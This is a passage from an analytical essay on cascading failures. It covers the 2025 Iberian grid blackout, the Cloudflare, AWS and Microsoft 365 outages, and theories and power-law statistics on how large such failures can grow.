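| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large solar and wind farms reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller plants lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
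| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:20 | The line to Morocco disconnects. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France stops, and the Iberian grid collapses. |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. Red Eléctrica reports that when they disconnected, the voltage at the nearby substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. The higher voltage then disconnected other plants that had also been absorbing reactive power.

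Some of these disconnections should not have happened. At Granada, the voltage was within limits on the main grid but too high on the lower-voltage side of the plants' own transformer. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's controls adjusted too slowly, and it calls this disconnection and several later ones inappropriate. It has an interest in that conclusion because other companies own the plants. The panel could not determine the cause of every disconnection. The plant owners said they had no fault recordings for some of them, according to a passage of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

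### Why load shedding failed

Load shedding worked as designed. In Spain it disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW of pumps at 49.3 Hz, and industrial and ordinary customers from 49 Hz. According to Red Eléctrica, industrial customers on the high-voltage grid accounted for 1,402 MW. With the pumps, that makes nearly 4,000 MW, well above the 2,500 MW lost before load shedding began.

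Disconnecting customers should have been enough if the problem had been a shortage of generation. But it also reduces the flow through the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Load shedding therefore corrected the frequency but worsened the voltage. Red Eléctrica found that it spread the overvoltage from the south of Spain to the north, where more plants disconnected. The direct-current line made the shortage worse because staff had set it to a constant flow to calm the earlier swings, so it kept sending 1,000 MW to France until the end.

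The panel's simulations found that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia, as UKERC notes, although some commentators blamed the blackout on the low inertia of a grid with so much solar power. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency but would not have lowered the voltage. Once the two countries were on their own, their frequency fell from 48.46 to 47.79 Hz in 1.1 seconds, or about 0.6 Hz per second, close to the rate in the isolated example.

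More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to the same simulations. Some existing capacity was idle. The French grid operator has automated about half of its comparable equipment, according to EPRI. EPRI also describes a 2022 fault in Sweden that lasted seven seconds, far longer than relays normally allow. Automatic controls switched 35 devices in quick succession, and no customer lost supply.

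### Why the collapse stopped at the French border

In the last seconds, the alternating-current lines from France carried up to 4.6 GW into Spain as the rest of the European grid made up part of the shortfall. The relays on those lines detected that Spain had fallen out of step and opened the breakers. The separation cut off a few gigawatts of outgoing flow from France, which a grid as large as Europe's can absorb. If the lines had stayed connected, the surges could have disconnected French lines and power stations too. As it was, France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant, according to Modern Power Systems.

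There was no similar boundary inside the peninsula. No generation had disconnected in Portugal before 12:33:18, but six seconds later the whole country had lost power. Cutting Portugal off from Spain might not have prevented the blackout there, because Portugal was importing more than 2,500 MW and, by INESC TEC's count, had less than 600 MW of its own conventional generation at the time.

Red Eléctrica argues that its protection system cannot confine an overvoltage to one part of Spain, because the grid is a dense mesh and nobody can know in advance which substations will be affected. EPRI agrees that a scheme to cut off the affected area would be difficult to design and very risky. Both instead recommend equipment that controls voltage continuously.

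### Restoration

France re-energised a first line into Spain at 12:44, 11 minutes after the blackout began, and Morocco reconnected at 13:04, according to ENTSO-E (2025). By about 13:30, several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, and the first line from Spain followed at 18:36.

Attempts to build up islands also failed in several parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, and engineers had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. According to POWER Magazine, the panel found that solar plants had destabilised the small islands by reconnecting without control, and that telephone systems at local network companies and power plants had failed. A black start depends on people being able to communicate when the public telephone network may have no power.

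After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the high-voltage grid was complete again at 00:22 the next day in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain. But the Spanish government's committee of inquiry dates the end of restoration to 14:36 on 29 April, 26 hours after the collapse (Committee 28-A, *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee*, 2025). At least seven people died from indirect consequences, three of them from carbon monoxide from emergency generators, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

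### Was this a bounded failure?

Supporters of the bounded view can point to the relays at the French border, which disconnected Spain from the rest of the European grid during the blackout. Engineers had installed and set them long before, so the limit on the failure was planned, not identified afterwards. The relays kept the rest of Europe running, which gave Spain a live grid to restart from. Most customers had electricity again within a day.

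Supporters of the inherent view can point out that the system met its operating rules at noon and had collapsed completely by 12:34. Red Eléctrica counts twelve successive failures, up to "N-12", and concludes that the incident went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. But most of the later failures were plants disconnecting because of the same rising voltage, which makes them closer to one common-cause failure than to a series of independent ones. The count therefore makes the blackout sound more like bad luck than it was.

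Spain's grid was also probably less secure than its operator believed. When Red Eléctrica decided how many conventional plants it needed, it assumed that every plant would meet its obligations, as it acknowledges in *The SO presents its report* (2025), but many did not. EPRI adds that Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before, causing plants and customers to disconnect. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review and have reasons to blame the grid operator, but the panel also found that voltage control had been ineffective. UKERC, which has no such stake, calls the conditions challenging but says they "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable".

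Better voltage control could probably have prevented the blackout, which makes it weaker evidence that such collapses are unavoidable. It is also limited evidence that failures stay bounded. The failure stopped at the first boundary that engineers had equipped to stop it, but by then it covered nearly all of two countries. A failure can grow larger when such boundaries are farther apart.

Europe's incident classification had the same gap as its defence plans. The high voltage that brought down the grid was more than 10% above normal in Spain for 16 seconds, but the official scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

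### Recommendations and what has happened since

The panel made 21 recommendations, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The main ones would:

- have solar and wind farms respond to voltage instead of absorbing a fixed proportion of reactive power;
- switch shunt reactors automatically;
- bring Spain's voltage limit down to the European 420 kV;
- check the protection settings of power plants, and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days;
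- redesign defence plans to react to fast voltage changes;
- test black-start plants every three years, and give grid operators and key plants 24 hours of independent communications.

Spain changed the rule for solar and wind farms on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, according to a statement by industry associations in Strategic Energy. Red Eléctrica had already asked for such a change and was still waiting for approval when the grid collapsed.

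Putting the rule into practice has taken longer. Plants began to follow real-time voltage instructions only on 17 March 2026. By the end of October, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 GW of renewable capacity for this service, out of a possible 32.5 GW (Acosta 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). An approved plant has passed the technical tests but does not necessarily provide the service all the time. Still, approvals have sped up, with 5 GW of the total coming within three months.

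In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has kept more gas plants running to control the voltage. This protects the grid, but it has cost wind and solar companies €120 million, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026). Acosta reports that Red Eléctrica has begun to schedule fewer gas plants for this purpose as more renewable plants join the voltage control service.

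Spain has been slow to update its emergency plans. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against the country for not updating its blackout response plan, which was due in January (RTVE, *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta*, 2026). Later that month the energy regulator, the CNMC, found outdated plans and failures at power plants (Qué!, *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC*, 2026). It also formally warned Red Eléctrica about poor coordination and began reviewing its protocols (Qué!, *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación*, 2026).

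The companies still disagree about who was at fault. In June 2026 the head of the large utilities' association again blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

Spain and Portugal have also asked the EU to help build more power lines to their neighbours. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that twice the capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Better voltage control is more urgent, and not only in Spain. A second ENTSO-E investigation has traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

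## How cloud and software companies limit a faulty change

A disturbance on a power grid has to travel along lines that relays can open, but a cloud company can send a faulty change to all its servers within seconds. Cloud companies therefore try to release changes slowly and to limit the damage a server can do after it receives a bad one.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, engineers widen a release only if monitoring shows no harm. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company, whose servers sit between websites and their visitors to block attacks and speed up traffic, does this several times a day. Each team decides in advance which measurements will show that a release has failed, how quickly to widen it, and what to do if it goes wrong. The new version goes first to Cloudflare's staff, then to non-paying customers, and then to a growing share of everyone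 else. If a measurement looks wrong at any stage, the release system automatically starts a *rollback*, which returns the servers to their last working version.

Suppose a company releases changes to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and its checks have an 80% chance of catching a fault at each of the first two stages.

| Outcome | Probability | Users exposed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
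| The first check catches the fault | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| The second check catches it | 16% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Both checks miss it | 4% | 100% | 4.0% |

In this example, a fault in a staged release reaches 6.4% of users on average, compared with 100% for an instant release. Most of the 6.4% comes from the few faults that reach everyone. Staging makes these universal failures 25 times rarer, but when one happens it still affects every user.

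The calculation also assumes that the second check is as likely to catch a fault the first one missed as any other fault. If both stages take the same measurements under the same conditions, a fault that passes the first will often pass the second. In the extreme case, where the second check adds nothing, one fault in five reaches everyone and the average exposure rises to 20.8%.

### Faults that appear only under heavy load

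Some faults pass every stage of a release. For example, a new version might make a server freeze when it receives more than 900 requests a second, when each server receives only 700 in the busiest hour of a normal day. The servers would look healthy whether the release had reached 1%, 10% or 100% of them, because widening the release does not increase the load on each server.

Months later, traffic rises by 20%, to 840 requests a second per server, and the servers keep working. On another day, 14% of the servers are out of service, so the others receive 814 each and also keep working. When both happen on the same day, each remaining server receives 977 requests a second, and the servers start to freeze.

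Engineers can find such a fault before it causes an outage by deliberately overloading test servers, if those servers resemble the real ones. If they find it only when it causes an outage, rollback may not help much, because the last working version is months old and they first have to work out which of many later changes to undo.

### Cells

A company can also divide a service into *cells*, independent copies that each handle only some of the customers. With 20 equal cells, a failure confined to one of them affects 5% of customers. The company can then release a change in stages, cell by cell. Cloudflare now runs several separate copies of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, and releases new versions first to the copy that handles only non-paying customers. In one week in spring 2026, it started more than 50 releases this way.

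Dividing a service into cells contains a failure only if the cells share nothing that can fail. In Google's June 2025 outage, every region had its own servers, but all the servers read policies from a database that copied a faulty entry around the world. A failure can also spread through traffic if the system sends a failed cell's users to a second cell, which must then handle the load that may have broken the first.

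### What a program does with bad data

Even a careful company will sometimes send out a settings file that its servers cannot read. Cloudflare distinguishes three ways a program can respond: it can *fail stale* and keep using the last good settings, *fail open* and let traffic pass without the check that the settings control, or *fail closed* and block the traffic.

The right choice depends on what the program protects. If a filter for automated visitors stops working, letting everyone through for an hour does a website little harm. If the program decides who may read medical records, blocking everyone is safer. Keeping the old settings is usually a good compromise, but an old list of authorized users may still include someone the hospital dismissed that morning.

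A program also has to recognize that something is wrong before it can use a fallback. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), moved its customer support site to another region during an outage. The site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

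### Cloudflare's outages, 2019 to 2025

Cloudflare's firewall compares web requests with thousands of rules to find malicious ones. On 2 July 2019 an engineer released a rule with a badly written search pattern, which overloaded the processors handling web traffic across the network. Websites that used Cloudflare showed error pages for 27 minutes.

*Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) lists eleven weaknesses that contributed to the outage. The company's tests checked whether a rule blocked the right requests but not how much computation it used. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a protection against patterns that use too much computation while trying to make the firewall more efficient. Cloudflare also let firewall rules skip the staged rollout it used for software, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The rule that caused the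 outage was not urgent, and it was only meant to run in a test mode that blocks nothing.

Staff identified the firewall as the cause 18 minutes after the release. They then had trouble switching it off, because they logged in to their control panel through a Cloudflare service that had failed with the rest of the network. They had to use a bypass they had rarely practised. Once they disabled the firewall worldwide, traffic recovered within two minutes.

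Cloudflare promised to release its firewall rules in stages, as it did its other software, except when responding to active attacks. It also promised to create emergency access to its control panel. Graham-Cumming wrote that the company believed "such an outage will never recur".

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had what it called its worst outage since 2019, the first in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had changed the access permissions in a database. Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build a file of traits that help a machine-learning model recognize automated visitors. After the change, the query returned duplicates, and the file grew past 200 traits, the most that the software on Cloudflare's servers could accept. The company distributed the file to its whole network, and the newer version of that software crashed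 when it read the file.

Engineers were updating the database gradually, which made the failure harder to diagnose. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern and an unrelated failure of Cloudflare's status page led staff to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

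Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was rolling out a higher memory limit in stages to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. But an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. In its report on this second outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that turning off the tool triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Requests amounting to 28% of the company's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

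Cloudflare's engineers had followed the standard procedure for a *kill switch*, a control that quickly disables a misbehaving rule, but nobody had used one on this type of rule before. The reliability blog Surfing Complexity discusses this in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability". After the November outage, Cloudflare had listed more global kill switches among its planned repairs.

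Cloudflare can't abolish instant changes because it also needs them to end outages. In December, the network recovered about a minute after engineers reversed the setting. It would be safer to allow instant changes only for restoring settings that have worked before and for using switches that engineers have tested. That rule would have blocked the December change but allowed its reversal.

### Did the 2019 gap recur?

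Cloudflare kept its 2019 promise in a narrow sense, because neither outage in 2025 came from a runaway search pattern or a new firewall rule. But the underlying gap was the same as in 2019. Cloudflare released software in stages but did not do the same for some settings that could stop the software. It had promised to close that gap for firewall rules and left it open for other settings. *Code Orange* acknowledges that the company had not applied its staged method to configuration changes.

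The access problem recurred during both outages in 2025, when Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings either, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed.

After the December outage, Cloudflare put repairs ahead of all other work and finished them in spring 2026. According to Cloudflare, a new tool called Snapstone packages configuration changes so that engineers can release them in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback. Servers that receive an unreadable file should keep the old one or, if they have none, let traffic pass. The company also created backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. It turned the lessons into written rules, and AI tools check all new code against them.

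Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because both faults caused errors as soon as servers received the change, and staged rollouts catch such faults best. The claim is weaker evidence about faults that stay dormant. Cloudflare also says only that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer take effect everywhere at once. It had a six-hour failure in February 2026, while the programme was still under way.

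### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the Northern Virginia region with automation that AWS had duplicated for safety. It first affected DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of servers. The automation updates DynamoDB's DNS records, which have to change whenever AWS adds or removes capacity.

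A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in separate zones of the region, and each copy can put the latest list into DNS. If one copy breaks down, the others can continue. The outage began when two working copies interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
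2. The Planner wrote many newer lists, and Enactor B put the newest one into DNS.
3. Enactor A finally replaced that list with its own. Its earlier check was out of date by then.
4. Enactor B, cleaning up old lists, deleted the one that Enactor A had just put into use.

DynamoDB's main address in the region then pointed to nothing. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the records by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the engineers finished restoring the records at 2:25 a.m.

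Recovery took almost 12 more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, can start a new one on a physical machine only if there is a current *lease*, a record that a management program is in charge of that machine. Leases have to be renewed regularly, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the night. When the database came back, a very large number of machines needed new leases at once.

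The recovery stopped because the management program was spending its time on requests that had already expired. Suppose the program can process 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 3,000 machines request leases, all of them get one within three minutes. If 100,000 do, the first 5,000 succeed and the other 95,000 requests expire. The program then spends 95 minutes working at full speed on expired requests, while the new attempts behind them expire too.

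AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work, much as grid operators shed load, and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

The next problem came from health checks. AWS's *load balancers*, which distribute traffic among servers, test their servers and stop using any that seem to have failed. New servers were starting before their network connections were ready, so some healthy equipment alternately failed and passed the tests. The system repeatedly removed capacity and put it back, which slowed the checks. Automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a failed zone, then took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

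The regional boundary limited much of the damage. Virtual servers already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But some problems reached other regions. Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management site even in those regions, and customers of its Redshift data service everywhere temporarily lost one way of running queries because a defect made Redshift send requests to a system in Northern Virginia.

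AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could repair the fault. It also planned to test its EC2 recovery procedure and limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 also came from a dormant fault. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that receive users' requests. The fix passed a staged rollout of several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to the preliminary report that Information Age obtained.

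The fix worsened *lock contention*, in which many tasks wait for something that only one can use at a time. A processor with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more can end up waiting. This made the newer, more powerful servers more vulnerable. Constantin reports that Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

About 15 hours before the main failure, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting application, caused its traffic to switch automatically from one gateway system to another. Microsoft had built two independent gateways of different designs to allow such a switch. The second gateway also carried Exchange Online, the company's email service, and some of its servers began to fail after the switch. These isolated failures were a warning, but Microsoft's high-priority alert about Exchange came only when the main outage began.

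Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance, which a company can postpone when load rises, in its final report of 20 November. Microsoft says that the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the North American peak would together have been within normal limits without the defect.

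Automatic redistribution of traffic then spread the failure from server to server. Engineers took about three hours to establish that the remaining servers were overloaded because so many others had failed, not because users were sending more traffic than usual. According to the preliminary report, "a separate issue" prevented the gaps between regions from stopping the spread.

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the company's rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier Windows code. They began installing it 15 hours after the outage started, according to the times in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Earlier restarts had failed because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it returned, so the engineers brought servers back in batches, starting with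 Asia-Pacific and then Europe.

Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) calls the outage one of the biggest in the history of Microsoft 365 and gives its official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes. It would have done more harm if email did not tolerate delay. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, although some messages to long-inactive consumer accounts expired.

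Exchange Online still depends on one gateway. Teams can switch between the two gateways, but Exchange cannot "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft, quoted in Office Watch. Some of Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027 and others have no date, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

### When redundancy spreads a failure

Whether spare servers contain a failure depends partly on arithmetic. Take a service with N servers, each receiving L requests a second and able to handle C. If k servers fail and the others share their traffic, each remaining server receives

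N × L / (N − k)

requests a second. The service survives if this is no more than C, which means that k can be at most N × (1 − L/C).

A service with 100 servers, a total capacity of 900 and a load of 700 can lose 22 servers and still carry the load. If traffic rises by 20%, it can lose only 6. If it loses more than it can spare, the mechanism that protected users starts a cascade of failures.

A hidden defect makes this limit hard to know. If engineers believe that each server can handle 1,200 requests a second, they will expect the service to survive the loss of 30 servers on the busier day, when it can actually survive the loss of only 6. Microsoft's statement that the conditions were within normal limits suggests this kind of error. Adding more servers with the same defect would have raised the limit but would not have provided a backup that worked differently.

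One remedy is to refuse some requests. If 30 of the 100 servers fail on an ordinary day, the other 70 each receive 1,000 requests a second and freeze. If they accept only 900 each, they can still serve 90% of the traffic. But to refuse the right amount, the company has to know the servers' true capacity or notice early enough that they are slowing down.

Spare copies can also fail together because they act on the same thing. The three Enactors at AWS ran in separate zones, but they all wrote to the same DNS record. If AWS had run only one Enactor, it would have had no other Enactor's work to overwrite, but updates would have stopped if it broke down. DynamoDB's copies in other regions were a better backup because customers reached them through different addresses.

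Moving traffic between regions involves a similar tradeoff. It protects users when one region loses power or equipment, but it can also spread an overload to other regions. If Microsoft's regions had kept their own traffic, the failure would probably have stayed in the busiest ones, and users there would have had no backup. Grid operators also accept leaving a region without backup when they disconnect it to protect the others, as the relays at the French border did in 2025.

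## The opposing view: very large failures are inherent in complex systems

Safety measures helped cause or spread the outages at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that such failures are unavoidable in some systems, however well people design and run them. His theory is one of the two main arguments that very large failures are inherent in complex systems. The other comes from physicists and engineers who have studied the sizes of past blackouts.

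### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and staff cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means the system has little slack. Steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, and nobody can pause the process or substitute something else.

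Perrow expected accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity produces combinations of small faults that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, although they may be rare. Some systems have only one of the two properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a lecture can wait a week if the lecturer falls ill, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

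At Three Mile Island, a relief valve correctly opened to release pressure but then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so staff believed it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the cooling system held too much water, so staff cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The valve was a safety device, and Perrow thought that adding more of them could make matters worse. Each new device can break or interact with everything already there. A system with 20 components has 190 possible pairs, and a 21st component adds 20 more. In 1966, a metal plate came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate late, as a safety measure. Safety devices also change how people behave. Perrow argued that ships' captains used radar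 partly to travel faster in fog, which gave up some of the safety it had brought.

These examples don't show that safety devices do more harm than good. Suppose a fault would black out a city in 1% of years. An automatic device stops 95% of these blackouts, but it malfunctions and causes one in 0.2% of years. The yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.25%, so the device is worth having, yet it causes four-fifths of the blackouts that still happen. Anyone who reads only accident reports will see safety devices causing accidents and miss the accidents they prevented. The same caution applies to the cloud outages.

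It is also unclear how well the theory fits power grids. In his chart of industries, Perrow placed grids among the tightly coupled systems, but closer in complexity to dams than to nuclear plants. The Iberian blackout was certainly tightly coupled, since the final cascade took less than two minutes. But high voltage was a known hazard in Spain, so complexity explains less of it. The AWS outage fits the theory better, because it came from an order of events that the designers had not anticipated, though none of the programs had broken down.

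Even if an accident is inevitable, knowing that is little help in predicting when it will happen. An accident with a 0.1% chance each year has a 3% chance of happening within 30 years and a 63% chance within 1,000 years. Perrow's theory provides no way to estimate the yearly chance.

### High-reliability organizations

From the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Their cases included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the California utility PG&E. They attributed the good records to habits that other organizations could in principle copy. Staff checked one another's work and could report their own mistakes without punishment. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem,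 regardless of rank.

This research counts against the idea that a system's structure determines whether it will fail. But the researchers chose these organizations because of their good records, and some of the habits are expensive. A carrier's crew trains constantly, and the Navy does not have to earn a profit. An operating company that bears only a small part of the cost of a large failure has less reason to pay for the same care.

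The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which made them look like a high-reliability organization. He found archival records of a series of dangerous mishaps, some involving the safety measures themselves, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better.

The two theories are hard to test against each other. When a careful organization has an accident, its admirers can say it had become less careful, and Perrow's followers can say that a complex system that has run safely for decades will still have its accident. Neither theory predicts how large the failures will be. The best evidence on their size is the record of past blackouts.

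### How rare is a very large blackout?

If blackout sizes follow a *power law*, the probability that a blackout exceeds a size x is

P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α)

where:

- x is the size, for example in megawatts of lost supply;
- α is the exponent, which determines how quickly larger blackouts become rarer;
- ∝ means "is proportional to".

With α = 1, a blackout ten times larger is only ten times rarer. In an *exponential distribution*, by contrast, the probability of a blackout larger than x megawatts is e^(−x/s), where s is the average size. Each additional megawatt reduces the probability by the same percentage, so very large blackouts almost never happen.

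Suppose a grid has 30 blackouts a year and one in ten exceeds 1,000 MW. The two distributions give the same probability of exceeding that size, but they soon diverge for larger blackouts.

| Size of blackout | Frequency under a power law with α = 1 | Frequency under an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 MW | 3 a year | 3 a year |
| Over 2,000 MW | 3 every 2 years | 3 every 10 years |
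| Over 5,000 MW | 3 every 5 years | Once in 3,300 years |
| Over 10,000 MW | 3 every 10 years | Once in 330 million years |

The two distributions look alike until a large blackout happens, so a planner who had seen only smaller ones could easily choose the wrong distribution. North America has had much larger blackouts than any in the table. One in August 1996 cut off 30,390 MW, and one in August 2003 cut off 61,800 MW and affected 50 million people.

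### What the North American records show

Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* and found that several measures of size had power-law tails. Weron and Simonsen extended the period in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, using the same database, which is drawn from utilities' reports to the government.

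| Period | Blackouts on record | With complete size data | Average per year | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1998 | 435 | 427 | 29 | 1 |
| 1984 to 2002 | 646 | 578 | 34 | 1 |

Weron and Simonsen conclude that large blackouts carry a much greater total risk than small ones, but this does not follow from the exponent alone. If α is 1 and cost is proportional to the power lost, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW cost as much in total as those of 100 to 1,000 MW, because they are ten times larger and ten times rarer. The large ones then cost more in total only if they last longer or do more damage per megawatt. Suppose a typical 1,000 MW blackout lasts 2 hours and a 10,000 MW one lasts 10 hours. The larger blackout leaves 50 times as much electricity undelivered, so even at a tenth of the frequency, blackouts of that size account for five times the total loss.

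The exponent is also uncertain, because only the largest blackouts determine it. If 50 of the 427 belong to the tail, the standard error is about 0.14, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. A blackout ten times larger would be 5 times rarer with an exponent of 0.7 and 20 times rarer with an exponent of 1.3. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), tested US blackouts from 1984 to 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. They found a power law plausible, with an exponent of about 1.3 in the notation used here, but could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the largest events eventually become rarer than a power law predicts.

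A power law for blackouts must also have an upper limit, because a blackout cannot exceed the demand on its grid. When α = 1, the average size would be infinite without this limit. If the power law runs from 100 MW to 100,000 MW, the average is about 690 MW. Raising the limit tenfold increases the average to only about 920 MW.

A grid's size limits how large a blackout can be, but it does much less to reduce the frequency of blackouts well below that limit. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart, 2018) calculates the effect for a simplified network in which every failed line adds the same load to each surviving line. In a network of N lines, the probability of losing at least k is √(1 − k/N) times the probability in an unlimited network. The finite size therefore reduces the probability of losing at least 20% of the lines by only 11%, but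 reduces the probability of losing at least 99% by 90%.

The limit also depends on where one grid ends and the next begins. Connecting national grids helps each keep running after the loss of a power station, but it makes the largest possible blackout larger.

### The model of upgrades and growing demand

A power law describes how often large blackouts happen but does not explain why. Carreras, Dobson, Newman and their colleagues looked for an explanation in the way grids grow. In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model for cascading failure blackouts* (2002), they raised the demand on a simplified grid and found that power-law tails appeared near certain critical levels of loading.

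The average number of further failures that each failure causes, often written b, helps to explain why these levels are critical. If b is below 1, a cascade eventually dies out, and a single initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − b) failures, including itself. That is 2 failures if b is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. At b = 1, cascades of every size occur and their sizes follow a power law. Above 1, a cascade either stops early by chance or spreads through a large part of the network.

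The next question is why a real grid would operate near b = 1. In *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (2004), the researchers added slow changes to their model: growing demand, new power stations and engineers' responses to failures. The result is a loop:

1. Demand grows, so lines run closer to their limits and b rises.
2. Blackouts become larger and more frequent.
3. Engineers upgrade the equipment that failed, and b falls.
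4. The new capacity allows the grid to carry more power, and demand grows until the margin has gone again.

The grid never settles at a safe distance from the critical point, because nothing prompts an upgrade while the grid is working well. Physicists call this *self-organized criticality*. Their standard example is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time. The pile steepens until it starts to slide, and the slides then keep it close to the steepest slope it can hold. Most slides are small, but occasionally one involves much of the pile. Carreras, Newman and colleagues ran the same statistical tests on the blackout records and on a computer model of a sandpile, and got results of the same form.

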